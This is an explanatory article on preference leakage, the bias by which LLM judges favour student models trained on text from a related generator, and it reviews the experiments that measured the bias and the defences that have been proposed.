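# Defences against AI judges that favour models trained by their relatives: separate judges, varied training data and contamination-resistant tests

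## How a model comes to be graded by a relative of its teacher

Preference leakage is a bias in the testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can appear when developers train one model on text written by a second, then use a close relative of the second model to grade the first model's answers. The grade tends to be higher than the answers deserve. Li, Sun and colleagues named the effect in *Preference Leakage* (February 2025), and the search for defences starts from their paper. The bias requires both grading by model and training on model-written text, and each practice became common for good reasons.

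### Why models grade models

A program can use an answer key to mark a multiple-choice question or check a sum, but no program can mark a travel post about Hawaii this way, because thousands of different posts would be good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) included a request for such a post in their test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had no reference answers, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference were of no use. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that collecting references doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can gather a set varied enough to cover all the valid answers.

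People can grade such answers, but they are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots, crowd workers take about ten hours to make 1,000 comparisons and cost $300. A grader built on OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same work in 24 minutes for under $14.

A language model that scores or compares the answers of other models is called a judge. Zheng and colleagues coined the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and gave the practice much of its early credibility by showing that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes model judges as a predominant way of evaluating language systems, but warns that people trust them too readily. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026)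 reviews the evidence on judges' biases and concludes that nobody should assume they are reliable.

### From verdicts to a win rate

A judge can mark a single answer, or it can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Marks tend to shift when the judge model changes, and they miss small differences. Pairwise comparison is more stable, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Many tests therefore compare every candidate (any model under evaluation) with one fixed model, the baseline.

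The order of the answers also affects a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. Test designers address this by running each comparison in both orders or by randomising the order.

For each question, the judge returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that it prefers the candidate's answer to the baseline's. The win rate is the mean of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. If a test had three questions and the judge returned 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate would be 60%. Some judges return only 1 or 0, in which case the win rate is the share of questions won. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%, so anything higher means that this judge, on these questions, preferred the candidate on average. The win rate depends on the judge, which is easy to forget when reading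 a ranking.

### Models that write training data

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. The result, a pretrained model, can continue a passage fluently but often makes a poor assistant. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers show it thousands of prompts, each paired with a good answer, and adjust its internal numbers to make similar answers more probable.

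Human writers are expensive, so developers often use a strong model to write the good answers that another model is trained on. Text produced this way is called synthetic data. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model trained on it is the student. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs to pass on the stronger model's abilities.

Alpaca was an early and famous student model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University (*Alpaca*, 2023) made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model, on 52,000 worked examples. In their first tests, it behaved much like text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. It cost them less than $600, and the low price encouraged many other developers to follow.

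### The two tests of 2024

Li, Sun and colleagues first measured preference leakage on two tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple instructions, gathered from several earlier collections. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, writes the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. A run costs less than $10. The test corrects for length because judges reward long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for detailed answers instead of concise ones, its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a statistical model that predicts each verdict from the candidate, the question and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. After the correction, the win rate was 41.9% when the model was asked to be concise and 51.6% when it was asked for detail.

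Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder questions, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). They began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They then drew 250 of the well-rated topics at random and took two prompts from each. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, compares each candidate's answers with those of an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, so testing a candidate takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20.

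The preference leakage experiments used questions from both tests but compared pairs of student models directly with each other, using three judges from three developers. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code, the newer Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

### Data contamination, the older problem

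Long before they used model judges, testers worried about a different problem, data contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model can then reproduce a memorised answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind, so its score overstates its ability. Fixed, public tests are the most exposed because their questions spread across the web, and developers train models on web text.

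Preference leakage comes from a relationship between the model that wrote the training data and the model that grades. A developer can therefore remove every test item from the training text and still get an inflated score.

### One chain from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a family of models called Heron, and a small team elsewhere has a pretrained model, Wren, that it wants to turn into an assistant. The team collects 30,000 prompts, the same number that Li, Sun and colleagues used for each of their students, and pays for Heron 2, the generator, to answer them all. The answers are mostly correct and share a format, with a one-sentence summary at the top, a bulleted list, and a short caution at the end.

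The team fine-tunes Wren on the 30,000 pairs. This trains Wren to imitate the whole of each answer, so it picks up the bullet points as well as the correct facts.

To score Wren, the team collects answers from Wren and from a baseline model made by a third company to 500 questions that were not among the 30,000. It picks Heron 2 Pro, the generator's larger sibling, as the judge because it is the strongest model available and the team already has an account. On most questions one answer is plainly better, and the judge picks it. When the answers are close, the judge favours Wren's because the layout is familiar. Wren wins 290 of the 500 comparisons, a win rate of 58%.

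Suppose also that an equally able judge with no tie to Heron would have given Wren 260 wins, or 52%. The thirty extra wins, all close calls, raised Wren's leaderboard score by six points, though nobody cheated and no test question leaked. The team would probably never find out, because in practice it would see only the 58%.

There are four places where the team could have cut this chain.

The quickest fix is to change the judge. A model from another company could have graded the same answers the same afternoon, with no retraining. But whoever picks the judge has to know which model wrote the training data. Wren's makers know this, while an outsider running a public leaderboard often would not, because, as Li, Sun and colleagues note, most developers don't disclose what went into their models' training.

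The team could have reduced the problem earlier, when it chose the training data. If it had bought answers from several unrelated models, or mixed in some written by people, Heron's layout would have been only part of what Wren learned. Only the team can do this, because someone who receives the finished model can't change the data it was trained on.

The test can also use questions with checkable answers, such as a calculation or a program that must run, which leave little room for the judge's taste. Fresh questions are the usual protection against data contamination, but Wren had never seen the 500 questions, so replacing them with newer ones of the same kind would have done nothing about the layout.

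Finally, if the team could estimate how much Heron 2 Pro adds to the scores of Heron-like answers, it could subtract that amount from the finished score, much as AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for length. The estimate would require outside evidence of what the verdicts should have been, such as a sample graded by people.

### Real leaderboards and the first proposals

The invented case has many real counterparts. Li, Sun and colleagues examined AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench, which all used GPT-4 models as judges. They found that all three graded candidates distilled from GPT models, including Alpaca and a similar chatbot called Vicuna. AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, so a model distilled from the GPT family was among the first it was built to grade.

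As early as 2023, AlpacaEval's documentation warned that a judge may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's own underlying model. It also reported, citing AlpacaEval's own rankings, that judges tended to prefer the outputs of similar models. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 beat the baseline 95.3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude beat it 88.4% of the time. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 77.0% and 75.8%. The gap fell from about seven points to about one, which suggests favouritism but is weak evidence for it. Claude's verdicts placed nearly all the models closer together, so some of the narrowing would have happened without any favouritism.

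The first version of the preference leakage paper left defences to other researchers. In one sentence of its impact statement, a short passage on the wider consequences of the work, Li, Sun and colleagues hoped that others would develop more reliable evaluation methods, more diverse sources of training data and contamination-resistant benchmarks. These benchmarks are tests whose items are unlikely to have been in the training data, or give little advantage to a model that has seen them.

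The researchers did not test separate judges, varied training data or contamination-resistant tests as defences. In the experiment that came closest, they trained students on mixtures in which a single generator had written 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the text, and people or various other models had written the rest. They did this to learn how much of one generator's text it takes to produce the bias, and did not present the mixing as a cure. None of the experiments used a contamination-resistant benchmark.

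The version that Li, Sun and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, omits the sentence about hopes. It reports trials of some remedies: rewriting the answers before the judge reads them, changing the judge's instructions, and adjusting its verdicts afterwards. It still uses the experiment with mixed training data to measure the bias, and the two tests are still AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

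## Preference leakage: its definition and the experiments that measured it

Li and colleagues define preference leakage by comparing two judges. A student that learned from the text of a generator, G, answers a set of questions. One judge, J, is related to G. The other, J′, has no tie to G but is about as good as J at telling strong answers from weak ones. Preference leakage occurs when J scores the student's answers higher, on average, than J′ does:

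E[ J(x, y) ] > E[ J′(x, y) ]

Here x is a question, y is the student's answer, J(x, y) is the score that J gives the answer, and E is the average over the questions and the answers the student might produce. In the invented Wren example, J is Heron 2 Pro, which gave a win rate of 58%, and J′ is the equally able judge that would have given 52%.

The definition has to require that the two judges are equally competent. If J′ couldn't follow a mathematical proof, it would give correct and botched proofs similar marks, so a student that wrote correct proofs would score lower with J′ than with J. The inequality would then hold even though J had favoured nobody. The judges also need to be equally strict, which the definition doesn't state. If J gave every answer nine out of ten and J′ gave every answer seven, the inequality would hold whoever wrote the answers. Pairwise comparison removes most of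 the effect of differing strictness, because a judge can't prefer both answers.

Li and colleagues attribute preference leakage to features that the student picks up from G's writing and that J is predisposed to like, such as style, format and wording, which have nothing to do with quality. In the first version of the paper, they used the term more loosely, for any situation in which the generator and the judge are related, even if the judge's verdicts are perfectly fair. The later definition describes an effect that experiments can test for.

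### Three kinds of relatedness

Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of link between generator and judge. The student model can come from a different company, as it did in the main experiment.

In the simplest case, the generator and the judge are the same model. A team with an account at one provider can set this up without thinking about it.

Li and colleagues call the second kind inheritance. It occurs when either of the two models was fine-tuned from the other or trained on the other's outputs. For example, a team might buy training text generated by a small model that learned from GPT-4, then use GPT-4 to grade the student trained on that text. The student has then learned indirectly from its judge, and the team may not know it.

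The third kind of link is membership of the same model family, such as two sizes or versions of GPT. These models usually share much of their architecture and pretraining data, so their preferences are likely to overlap. In the experiments, the bias was weaker when the models were less closely related, and it was smallest between distant members of a family.

### The main experiment

Three models served as both generators and judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-flash and Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. The students were Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, and Qwen-2.5-14B, from Alibaba. "7B" and "14B" give their sizes in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Li and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of both students because the ready-made assistant versions might already have learned from another model's text.

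The researchers drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and had each generator answer all of them. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on each of the three resulting datasets, which gave three Mistral students and three Qwen students. Students built from the same pretrained model were planned to differ only in which generator had written their training answers.

The students then answered the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues formed every possible pair of the three Mistral students, did the same with the Qwen students, and had all three judges compare the answers from each pair. If the judges were equally able and favoured no student, they should have produced about the same win rates.

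They didn't. These are the AlpacaEval win rates for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student, and they disagreed about which of the two was better.

### The preference leakage score

To turn such a table into one number, Li and colleagues write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of i. WR(i, i) is then a judge's verdict on its own student, and WR(i, j) is the rival judge's verdict on that same student. The next step is to average the two:

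AVG(i, j) = ( WR(i, i) + WR(i, j) ) / 2

Each judge's excess, X, is the amount by which its verdict on its own student lies above this average, as a fraction of the average:

X(i, j) = ( WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j) ) / AVG(i, j)

The preference leakage score, PLS, is the mean of the two judges' excesses:

PLS(i, j) = ( X(i, j) + X(j, i) ) / 2

For GPT-4o's student, the average is (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95. GPT-4o's own verdict, 55.1, is 9.15 points above that average, or 19.9% higher. For Gemini's student, the average is (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05. Gemini's own verdict, 63.2, is also 9.15 points above the average, or 16.9% higher. The mean of the two percentages is 18.4%.

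(The first version of the paper describes WR with the indices swapped, the judge first and the student second. Taken literally, that would average one judge's verdicts on two different students, which always gives 50% on a test without ties. The worked example in that version nevertheless follows the order used above.)

It's no accident that 9.15 turns up twice. AlpacaEval has no ties, so each judge's two win rates add up to 100, and whatever a judge adds to one student it takes from the other. Let D be the gap between the two judges' win rates for GPT-4o's student, 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points, and let m be their average, 45.95. The whole formula then shrinks to

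PLS = 25 × D / ( m × (100 − m) )

When the students are evenly matched, m is 50 and the score is D, written as a percentage. A score of 18.4% then means that two judges who read the same answers disagreed by about 18 points, not that either judge inflated a grade by 18%.

The formula magnifies the gap between two judges when one's student is much stronger than the other's. The judges LLaMA and Gemini differed by 16.9 points on their Mistral students, less than GPT-4o and Gemini did, but their score was higher, at 19.8%, because Gemini's student was much stronger than LLaMA's.

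### The scores

| Generators and judges | Student model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
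| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The four rows that involve Gemini show a large effect, and the two that pair GPT-4o with LLaMA show almost none. (The first version gave −6.7% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and LLaMA on Arena-Hard, but its own win rates work out to −1.5%, the figure in later versions.)

Li and colleagues noticed that scores are generally higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval and suggested that harder questions, or a different mix of questions, might be the reason. Much of the difference seems to come from how Arena-Hard treats ties. Its judges can declare a tie, which counts as a win for neither side, and they did so on 35% to 40% of the questions for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Ties therefore lower the win rates, and because the score is calculated by dividing by win rates, the score rises. If each tie counted as half a win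 for each side, the 28.7% would fall to 17.7%, a little below the AlpacaEval figure. The same change would lower the mean Arena-Hard score of the four Gemini rows from 26.1% to 16.8%, compared with 18.8% on AlpacaEval.

The effect is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Li and colleagues redrew the 500 Arena-Hard questions at random 10,000 times (bootstrapping) to see how often a score above zero might arise by chance. All four Gemini rows passed the test comfortably, and the two others failed it. They also got nearly the same scores in three runs of the experiment, though they don't say whether they retrained the students each time.

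The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more. When Li and colleagues rewrote them, the preference leakage score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. A difference of a few points between two such scores therefore doesn't mean much.

Two extensions tested the effect in Chinese and with a fourth model. With a newer student, Qwen-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini produced an average score of 32.1% when the training data and tests were in Chinese, against 25.7% in English. The fourth model was Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Its pairings with GPT-4o and with Gemini scored between 10% and 15% on average, while its pairings with LLaMA scored −3.5% and 0.9%. LLaMA's score was high only when it was paired with Gemini.

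### Which judge is wrong?

The score doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each judge. Suppose that GPT-4o's Mistral student deserved to win 55.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with Gemini's student. GPT-4o would then be a fair judge, and Gemini would have favoured its own student by 18.3 points. If the true figure were 36.8%, all of the bias would be GPT-4o's, and if it were anywhere in between, both judges would be biased. The score is 18.4% in every case because its formula doesn't include the true figure.

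A bias that both judges share goes undetected for the same reason. If GPT-4o and Gemini both gave GPT-4o's student ten points too many, the student's win rate would rise by ten points under each judge and the gap between the two rates would not change.

Some outside standard has to break the deadlock, and Li and colleagues collected a small one. Three trained annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the majority decided each comparison. The following table sets each judge's win rate for its own student beside the human one, in percent:

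| Judge | Opponent of the judge's student | Judge's win rate for its student | Human win rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 | GPT-4o's student | 59.8 | 47.0 | +12.8 |
| Gemini-1.5 | LLaMA's student | 82.9 | 64.0 | +18.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini's student | 58.4 | 53.0 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA's student | 67.8 | 62.0 | +5.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini's student | 39.0 | 36.0 | +3.0 |
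| LLaMA-3.3 | GPT-4o's student | 27.9 | 38.0 | −10.1 |

Gemini seems to have shown most of the favouritism. GPT-4o showed a little, and LLaMA judged its own student more harshly than the annotators did when the opponent was GPT-4o's student. Li and colleagues suspect that when a generator has a very distinctive style, its students have more to copy, which strengthens its preference for them as a judge. With only 100 questions, each percentage from the annotators could be off by about ten points either way, so the smaller differences may be noise. The annotators also agreed with each other only 78.6% of the time.

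These figures also help explain the puzzling near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA. In the first version, Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 favours LLaMA models and that this favour extended to LLaMA's students. Their evidence came from older MT-bench comparisons, where GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2's answers to those of several other models 79.5% of the time and people did so 73.6% of the time. But in the sample of 100 questions, GPT-4o gave LLaMA's student only 32.2% of the wins, compared with 38.0% from people, and LLaMA gave it even fewer. Both judges favoured GPT-4o's student, and a shared preference cancels out of the score, so a preference leakage score near zero is weak evidence that two judges are fair.

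### Training method and question type

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments on a single pair, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair showed one of the strongest effects, so the figures are better for comparing conditions than for judging how large the bias usually is.

One follow-up varied how the student learned from the generator:

| Method | What the generator supplies | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
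|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30,000 answers to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Verdicts on pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| In-context examples | Four sample answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

In DPO, a developer takes two answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people, then had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better answer in each pair. With in-context examples, the model stays unchanged, but its prompt includes four of the generator's answers, which it can imitate.

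Li and colleagues attribute the large drop from 23.6% to 5.2% to DPO itself, arguing that learning from pairs reduces memorisation. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the DPO students had been trained on human writing. The generator also gave them verdicts, whereas it gave the fine-tuned students whole answers to copy. A student that never imitates a generator's prose has less chance to pick up its layout and phrasing, whichever training method the developer uses.

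Another analysis used GPT-4o to sort the test questions by subject. Mathematics had the lowest preference leakage score, at 7.7%. Business, daily life and science came next, all between 16% and 18%, followed by writing at 21.0%, other questions at 23.8% and programming at 31.4%.

The low figure for mathematics makes sense, since a sum has one right answer. The figure for programming is more surprising, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. But the judges in these tests only read the code, and two working programs can differ in their comments, structure and accompanying explanation. Li and colleagues group programming with writing, as a subject in which many answers are acceptable.

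Li and colleagues also sorted the reasons the judges gave for their verdicts. The score was lowest for reasons about completeness (27.9%) and highest for reasons about fairness and responsibility (32.4%). They interpret this as more bias on subjective criteria, but the spread is under five points, and GPT-4o did this sorting too. The evidence from question types is much stronger.

### Do the judges recognise their students?

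A judge might favour its student, a model trained on the judge's own text, because it detects its own influence in the student's answers. Li and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise their students' answers using two tasks. In one, the judge received a single answer and had to classify whether it came from its student. In the other, it received two answers and had to pick the one from its student.

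Guessing would give about 50%. With single answers, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and LLaMA 41.8%. With pairs, the figures were 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8%. Li and colleagues describe these results as roughly chance. That fits most of the figures, but LLaMA's 29.8% is well below chance, which suggests that it tended to pick the wrong answer for some consistent reason. In the first version of the paper, Gemini had the worst result on this test, 25.4%, and was also the judge that most favoured its own students. The favouritism doesn't seem to require recognition that a judge can report when asked.

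The answers nevertheless contain these traces. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on 80% of the three students' answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Wadhwa and colleagues, cited in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), also showed that students' outputs often preserve an identifiable footprint of their teacher.

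The comparison was uneven because BERT had thousands of labelled examples to learn from and the judges had none. BERT's success shows that the students write differently from one another, but not which differences the judges respond to. Li and colleagues later had a model rewrite the answers to remove their style or format. The scores of the two pairs with strong leakage fell, which suggests that the judges respond partly to those features.

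Given the results of the recognition test, asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest won't work as a defence. A separate classifier might be able to flag a conflict if there are sample answers from students of each generator to train it on.

### Student size

The two versions of the paper draw opposite conclusions about how the student's size affects bias. In February 2025, Li and colleagues reported that larger students cause more bias. They compared two student models, and Qwen-2.5-14B had higher bias scores than Mistral-7B. They reasoned that a larger model learns more of the generator's hidden preferences, just as larger models memorise more test questions.

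But Qwen and Mistral differ in far more than size. For the later version, Li and colleagues trained 13 students of various sizes from three series of models, with GPT-4o and Gemini as generators and judges, and concluded that smaller students show more bias. The average scores were:

| Series | Scores from the smallest student to the largest |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 1B: 26.8%, 3B: 24.5%, 8B: 23.4% |
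| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 31.1%, 1.5B: 30.6%, 3B: 35.4%, 7B: 27.2%, 14B: 27.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B: 31.8%, 1.7B: 30.2%, 4B: 24.1%, 8B: 25.7%, 14B: 25.6% |

The new explanation is that small models can learn only constantly recurring features, such as format, while large ones also learn the substance. This is plausible, but so was the old explanation, and each was devised to fit the results available at the time. The later evidence is clearly better because it compares sizes within a series, but the trend is modest and uneven. The 3B model has the highest score in the Qwen-2.5 series, and the Qwen-3 scores barely change above 4B. All 13 students scored above 23%, so no size in this range prevents preference leakage.

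### Evidence from a real leaderboard

The results so far come from student models that Li and colleagues trained for their experiments. To test whether preference leakage also distorts real rankings, they compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which a GPT-4 model judges, with Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna appear on both leaderboards. If GPT-4 favours models that learned from its family, the Vicuna models should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena.

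The three models gained an average of 1.33 places, or four in total, in a list of 41. GPT-4, whose rank could benefit from self-preference, gained one place. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, perhaps more than self-preference does.

This evidence is thin because the researchers give no figure for how far unrelated models typically move between the two lists, and shifts of one or two places would be unremarkable when the questions and the graders both differ. Better evidence is hard to get because, as they point out, developers have publicly documented few pairs of teacher and student. The controlled experiments show that the bias exists under the conditions tested, but how much it has changed any public ranking remains largely unknown.

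### Newer models

The judges in the main experiment date from 2024. Gemini-1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran the experiment that removed style, so they used Gemini-2.0 as a judge instead. Before rewriting, the three pairs scored 17.5%, 2.3% and 18.8%, close to the AlpacaEval scores of the original Mistral students. Nobody appears to have repeated the full design, in which several generators each judge all the students, on models released in 2026.

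The closest attempt comes from a project to build a coach for trainee dental hygienists. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching conversations. They kept 200 for testing and trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Two judges then each marked the trained models' answers on seven criteria: Claude Sonnet 5.5, a relative of the generator, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is unrelated to it.

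DeShong and colleagues couldn't calculate a preference leakage score because both students had the same teacher. Instead, they tested whether the gap between Claude's and GPT's marks widened as the amount of Claude-written training data grew. For correctness, marked from 0 to 1, the gap widened by 0.109 for the Qwen student and narrowed by 0.053 for the Granite student. Across all seven criteria and both students, they could distinguish nine of the 14 changes from zero. Three of the nine were in the direction that favouritism would predict, and six were in the opposite direction. No criterion showed the predicted change in both students, and they concluded that the evidence didn't support a bias towards the data's source.

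The trial could easily have missed preference leakage. Even the smallest training set contained about a thousand answers by Claude, which may be enough to pass on its style, in which case more data would have added little. The trial also had no model trained on another generator's answers for comparison, and no dental expert graded the answers.

The marks also show why the definition needs judges of equal strictness. Claude gave the fully trained Granite student 0.880 for correctness. Among judges with no tie to the generator, GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.730 and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it gave it 0.927. GPT-6.1 Sol was a hard marker, so comparing Claude with it alone would wrongly suggest favouritism.

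Two other studies examined judges grading members of their own family directly, with no student in between. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge supports a candidate than human graders do, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges. By this measure, GPT-5 favoured the older GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports extra support for relatives in all four families of open-weight models (models anyone can download) that it covers, and notes that its setting is not a training pipeline with possible preference leakage. Newer judges evidently still favour their relatives. Neither study tests whether this preference still reaches an unrelated student through its training data, and the dental trial is the only direct test of that on the newest models so far.

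## Telling favouritism from better answers

In the invented example, the team saw only Wren's win rate of 58% and couldn't tell whether the judge was biased or Wren was good. If the team then changed judges and the figure fell, it still wouldn't know whether it had removed a bias or picked a worse judge. Anyone testing a defence first needs a way to tell favouritism from better answers.

The Heron models can also illustrate three easily confused biases. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, as might happen when Heron 2 grades Heron 2. Family preference is a tendency to overrate a relative's answers, as might happen when Heron 2 Pro grades Heron 2. In preference leakage, the model being graded can come from another company, as when Heron 2 Pro overrates Wren because Wren learned from Heron 2's text.

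Most attempts to separate bias from quality deal with self-preference and family preference, which researchers can study in existing models without training any students.

### Holding the candidate fixed

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues showed how easily a judge's preference for better answers can be mistaken for bias. They collected answers from four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2, and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. For each of 194 prompts, they paired the families' answers in all six possible ways and showed each pair, in both orders, to a judge from each family, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measured family preference rather than self-preference.

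A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. Each comparison divides one point between two families, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen's judge is badly biased and Yi's is fair.

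But the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so even an unbiased judge would have given Qwen more support. Across the four families, the naive measure correlated at 0.95 with ability, which the researchers estimated from all the verdicts.

The remedy is to have different judges score the same answers, so that answer quality doesn't affect the comparison. Yi's answers got 0.497 from Yi's own judge and an average of 0.421 from the three other judges. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from Qwen's own judge and 0.544 from the others. In both cases, the model's own judge scored its answers 0.076 higher.

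| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Naive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | about 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | about 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

(Llama's lift differs by 0.001 from the gap between its two columns because of rounding.) Llama and Gemma also score about the same on the naive measure, although Gemma's lift is more than twice as large.

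A little algebra explains the pattern. Write the support that judge j gives candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is the candidate's strength relative to the average, and g(j, c) is whatever judge j adds or takes away for that candidate in particular. The strengths sum to zero over the four candidates, and the g terms sum to zero over the candidates for any one judge and over the judges for any one candidate. For a family f, the two measures then work out as

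naive measure = 4/3 × ( b(f) + g(f, f) )

lift = 4/3 × g(f, f)

The naive measure includes the candidate's strength, which the lift excludes. For Qwen, strength contributes 0.084 and the judge's particular support 0.076, giving a naive measure of 0.160. The judge's support for Yi is also 0.076, but Yi's weak answers contribute −0.080, so the naive measure is −0.004 and hides the bias.

The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues found that this was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten in May 2026. The true preference may be stronger. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and each of these pairs counts as a draw, so any favouritism in it is not measured.

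### Could something other than favouritism produce the lift?

To check the result against human judgement, Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and all four AI judges had given verdicts on 248 of those. In a statistical model of these 248 pairs, coming from the judge's own family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45% (a coefficient of 0.370). If the judges had just been rewarding better answers, controlling for the human verdicts should have shrunk this coefficient, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. The check is independent of the judges but noisy, because the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs.

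Differences in the judges' skill are harder to rule out. A careless judge gives every candidate about 0.5, which is too high for a weak family, while a discerning judge gives a strong family a higher score than other judges do. Models that answer poorly also tend to judge poorly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging across 11 models of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 for mathematics, general knowledge and programming respectively. A weak family with a careless judge and a strong family with a discerning one could therefore both score higher with their own judge than with others, without any favouritism.

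This could explain part of the lift for Yi and Qwen, but it can't explain Gemma's. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers almost exactly 0.5, and Qwen's judge was the most consistent when the order changed. The other judges rated Gemma's answers below average, at 0.459, and Gemma's own judge was the least consistent, contradicting itself on 78.8% of pairs. Inconsistent judging could have raised Gemma's score towards 0.5, but not to the 0.543 its judge gave.

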